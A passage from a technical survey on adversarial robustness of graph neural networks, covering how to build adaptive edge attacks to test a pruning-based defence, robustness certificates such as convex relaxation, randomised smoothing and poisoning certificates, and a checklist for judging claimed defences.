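if the edges are independent. This formula is exact for whole edges, and new edges have an effect from the start. Subtracting w_uv gives the entry for distance 2. Repeating the step gives a stand-in for order 3, but with a table of all node pairs this takes about 20 billion multiplications on Cora each time.

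Pruning is the other obstacle, so the attacker should start with false edges that pruning would not remove. The attacker can compute the feature distances used for pruning in advance, because editing edges does not change them.

However, that restriction would miss a different kind of attack. Suppose u has four real neighbours, and the attacker joins it to v, which has ten neighbours with features closer to u's than those of u's real neighbours. Node u now has degree 5, so it keeps about ten candidates under the preprint's pruning rule, or about five under the stricter rule of the 2021 version. Under either rule, v's ten neighbours can fill all the places. If they are at distance 2 and have a weight of about 0.003, as on Citeseer, they contribute almost nothing. Adding one false edge then acts like deleting u's four real edges, even though pruning removes the false edge itself. A second search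 should therefore allow any edge.

The complete test would run as follows:

1. Train VPN on the clean graph and fix its weights.
2. Try graphs altered by attacks on a GCN and on other defences. For single targets, add a brute-force search, starting with the 2,707 possible pairs that include the target on Cora. VPN's wider reach makes a search over all relevant pairs much slower than for a GCN.
3. Run a projected gradient attack on the stand-in, using the tanh loss for global attacks. Search once among edges that survive pruning and once among all edges, with the hard pruning rule switched off where it blocks gradients.
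4. Convert the result to whole edges. Recompute the distances, both rounds of pruning and the normalisation on the attacked graph, and measure the accuracy of the unmodified VPN.
5. For each budget, report the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks achieved.

The same attacks should also target a plain GCN with the same pruning and an unpruned VPN that gives distant neighbours substantial weight. Otherwise, a good result on Citeseer might come from the pruning alone.

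### Certificates for a fixed network

A defence that withstands a careful attack may still fail against a better one. Certifying a trained network's prediction requires finding the smallest margin between the current class and any other class over all permitted changes. If this minimum is positive, the prediction cannot change. The ReLU makes this minimum hard to compute exactly.

**Convex relaxation.** *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) replaces the ReLU with a set of linear constraints. If the input x to a ReLU always lies between −1 and 3, the relaxed output may take any value that is at least 0, at least x and at most 3(x + 1)/4. At x = 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxed one can be as high as 0.75. The relaxed problem includes every real outcome and some impossible ones, so its minimum margin is never higher than the true minimum.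 If the relaxed minimum is positive, no allowed attack can change the prediction.

This certificate covers changes to node features but not to edges. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) generalises it to limits on the attacker that weight added and deleted features differently, but still keeps the edges fixed. When edges can change, the entries of Â also become unknowns, and the problem contains products of two unknowns. Zügner and Günnemann extended the approach to edge changes in 2020 by bounding these products.

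*Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (2019) gave the first certificate for graph networks under edge changes. It covers PageRank-style models, which score each node from its own features and then spread the scores along the edges. A node's final score is an average of the scores of the nodes where random walks from it stop. The attacker's choice of edges determines where a walk can go next, so finding the worst graph becomes a decision problem with one choice at each node. The method can solve this problem exactly when each node has its own budget for edge changes, but it relies on a relaxation when there is a budget for the whole graph. An exact solution can also show that a node is not robust.

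**Randomised smoothing** works with any network. It makes many random copies of the graph, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. In a simple version, each copy drops each edge independently with probability p. If an attacker adds m edges, a copy loses all of them with probability pᵐ, and the network's answer on that copy is the same as without the attack. A class with a share q of the votes on the clean graph therefore keeps at least q × pᵐ of the votes after the attack, and still wins if this is above one half.

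The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which such a guarantee holds. Deletions have a larger radius than additions in this scheme, because the class keeps its majority as long as pᵐ is above 2(1 − q). With q = 0.95, the radii are:

| Share of edges dropped | Added edges | Deleted edges |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 3 |
| 75% | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 6 | 21 |

A guarantee against six false edges therefore requires a network that works with only a tenth of the edges, or about 0.4 neighbours per node on Cora. The guarantee applies to the smoothed vote, not the original network, and it holds only with high probability because smoothing estimates q from random copies.

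### Certifying against poisoning

These certificates assume a fixed network or fixed training data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the attacker change the graph before training. They divide the edges into k groups by hashing the features of each edge's two endpoints, and train one network per group. Each edge belongs to exactly one group, so adding or removing an edge can change at most one of the k networks' votes.

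If 600 of 800 networks vote for one class and 150 for the runner-up, the winner leads by 450 votes. One edit can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The radius is therefore 225 edits, or 224 if a tie would go to the runner-up. With k networks, no prediction can have a radius above k/2. For k = 800, that limit is 400 edits, which is 5% of the edges in Cora-ML and 0.9% of those in Pubmed.

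With 1,000 groups, the same idea guarantees 50% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image collection even if an attacker changes 392 training labels. Graphs are harder because they are sparse. With 800 groups, each network gets only about ten of Cora-ML's 7,981 edges. Gosch and colleagues therefore first train a network on each group and then link nodes that it confidently puts in the same class. A second network trains on this denser graph and casts the vote. The guarantee still holds because the extra edges come only from that group's data.

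The method clearly improves on simple partitioning, but its practical advantage is small. In the edge-poisoning tests, it reached about 76% accuracy before any attack. A network that ignores the edges, and so cannot be affected by edge edits, reached 74% on Cora-ML and 73% on Pubmed. The certificate is useful only while the accuracy it guarantees is higher than this network's, which leaves a margin of two or three percentage points.

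It also assumes that the attacker cannot change the features. When the attacker can change both edges and labels, the smaller graphs allow only about ten groups, and hardly any predictions can be certified as safe from even one change.

Other recent certificates cover less. Gosch and colleagues report that a 2025 method, which also divides the graph, guarantees lower accuracy under edge poisoning than a network that uses no edges achieves. Certificates from 2025 for poisoned features and labels apply only to infinitely wide networks. A 2024 method based on randomised smoothing covers attackers who inject new nodes, but not those who edit edges between existing nodes.

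### Which certificates could cover a powered operator

In the earlier tree-like example, one false edge added 49 node pairs to a VPN layer of order 3, compared with one pair in a GCN layer. A relaxation that lets the entries for these pairs change independently would guard against a much stronger attacker than any real one, so it would certify very little. A tighter relaxation would have to describe how each edge affects all the distances and which pairs remain after pruning.

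| Certificate | Changes covered | VPN | r-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation, 2019 | Features, after training | Only if pruning stays fixed | Yes |
| Extension to edges, 2020 | Edges, after training | Needs new bounds for distances and pruning | Yes |
| PageRank-style method | Edges, after training | No | No |
| Randomised smoothing | Edges, after training | Yes, for a vote | Yes, for a vote |
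| Voting over edge groups | Edges or labels, before training | Yes, for a vote | Yes, for a vote |

The entries for r-GCN assume it predicts with Â alone. Even the certificate for features does not apply directly to VPN, because changing a node's features can change which neighbours VPN keeps.

The voting methods avoid the problem of many changed entries if each network builds its powered operator after receiving its own group of edges, because a false edge then affects only one vote. But powering may help little there. A group of ten edges contains few paths to extend, and once the method has added many extra edges, a powered graph could soon connect almost every pair of nodes. Random copies with 0.4 neighbours per node also contain few long paths. These certificates could therefore give VPN a valid guarantee without showing that its operator is better than Â.

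### A checklist for a claimed defence

Besides testing attacks, Ngo and colleagues examined how papers evaluate them. They found that studies often tune networks for a particular attack, rely on fixed data splits or pick targets that include too few high-degree nodes. Together with the evidence on adaptive attacks, this suggests checking the following points:

- **Knowledge:** Did the attacker optimise against the defended network, with any blocked gradients repaired? "We used PGD" often means that the edits came from a plain GCN.
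- **Variety:** Do the attacks include deletions, edges to hubs and a naive baseline, and does the paper report the strongest result for each budget?
- **Final test:** Does the reported accuracy come from the complete defence on a graph with whole edges?
- **Setting:** Did the defence train on the altered graph if the paper claims protection against poisoning? For evasion, were the test nodes absent during training, so that the network could not memorise them?
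- **Baselines:** Does the defence beat a well-tuned GCN, a simple similarity filter and a network that ignores the edges?
- **Cause:** Does the paper test each component separately, so that pruning or self-training does not get mistaken for a better operator?
- **Noise:** Do the error margins cover several data splits and several attacked graphs, as well as random starting points?
- **Range:** Do the tests include targets with many and few edges, and graphs other than Cora and Citeseer?
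- **Guarantee:** If there is a certificate, which changes does it cover, and at what radius does its guaranteed accuracy fall below that of a network without edges?
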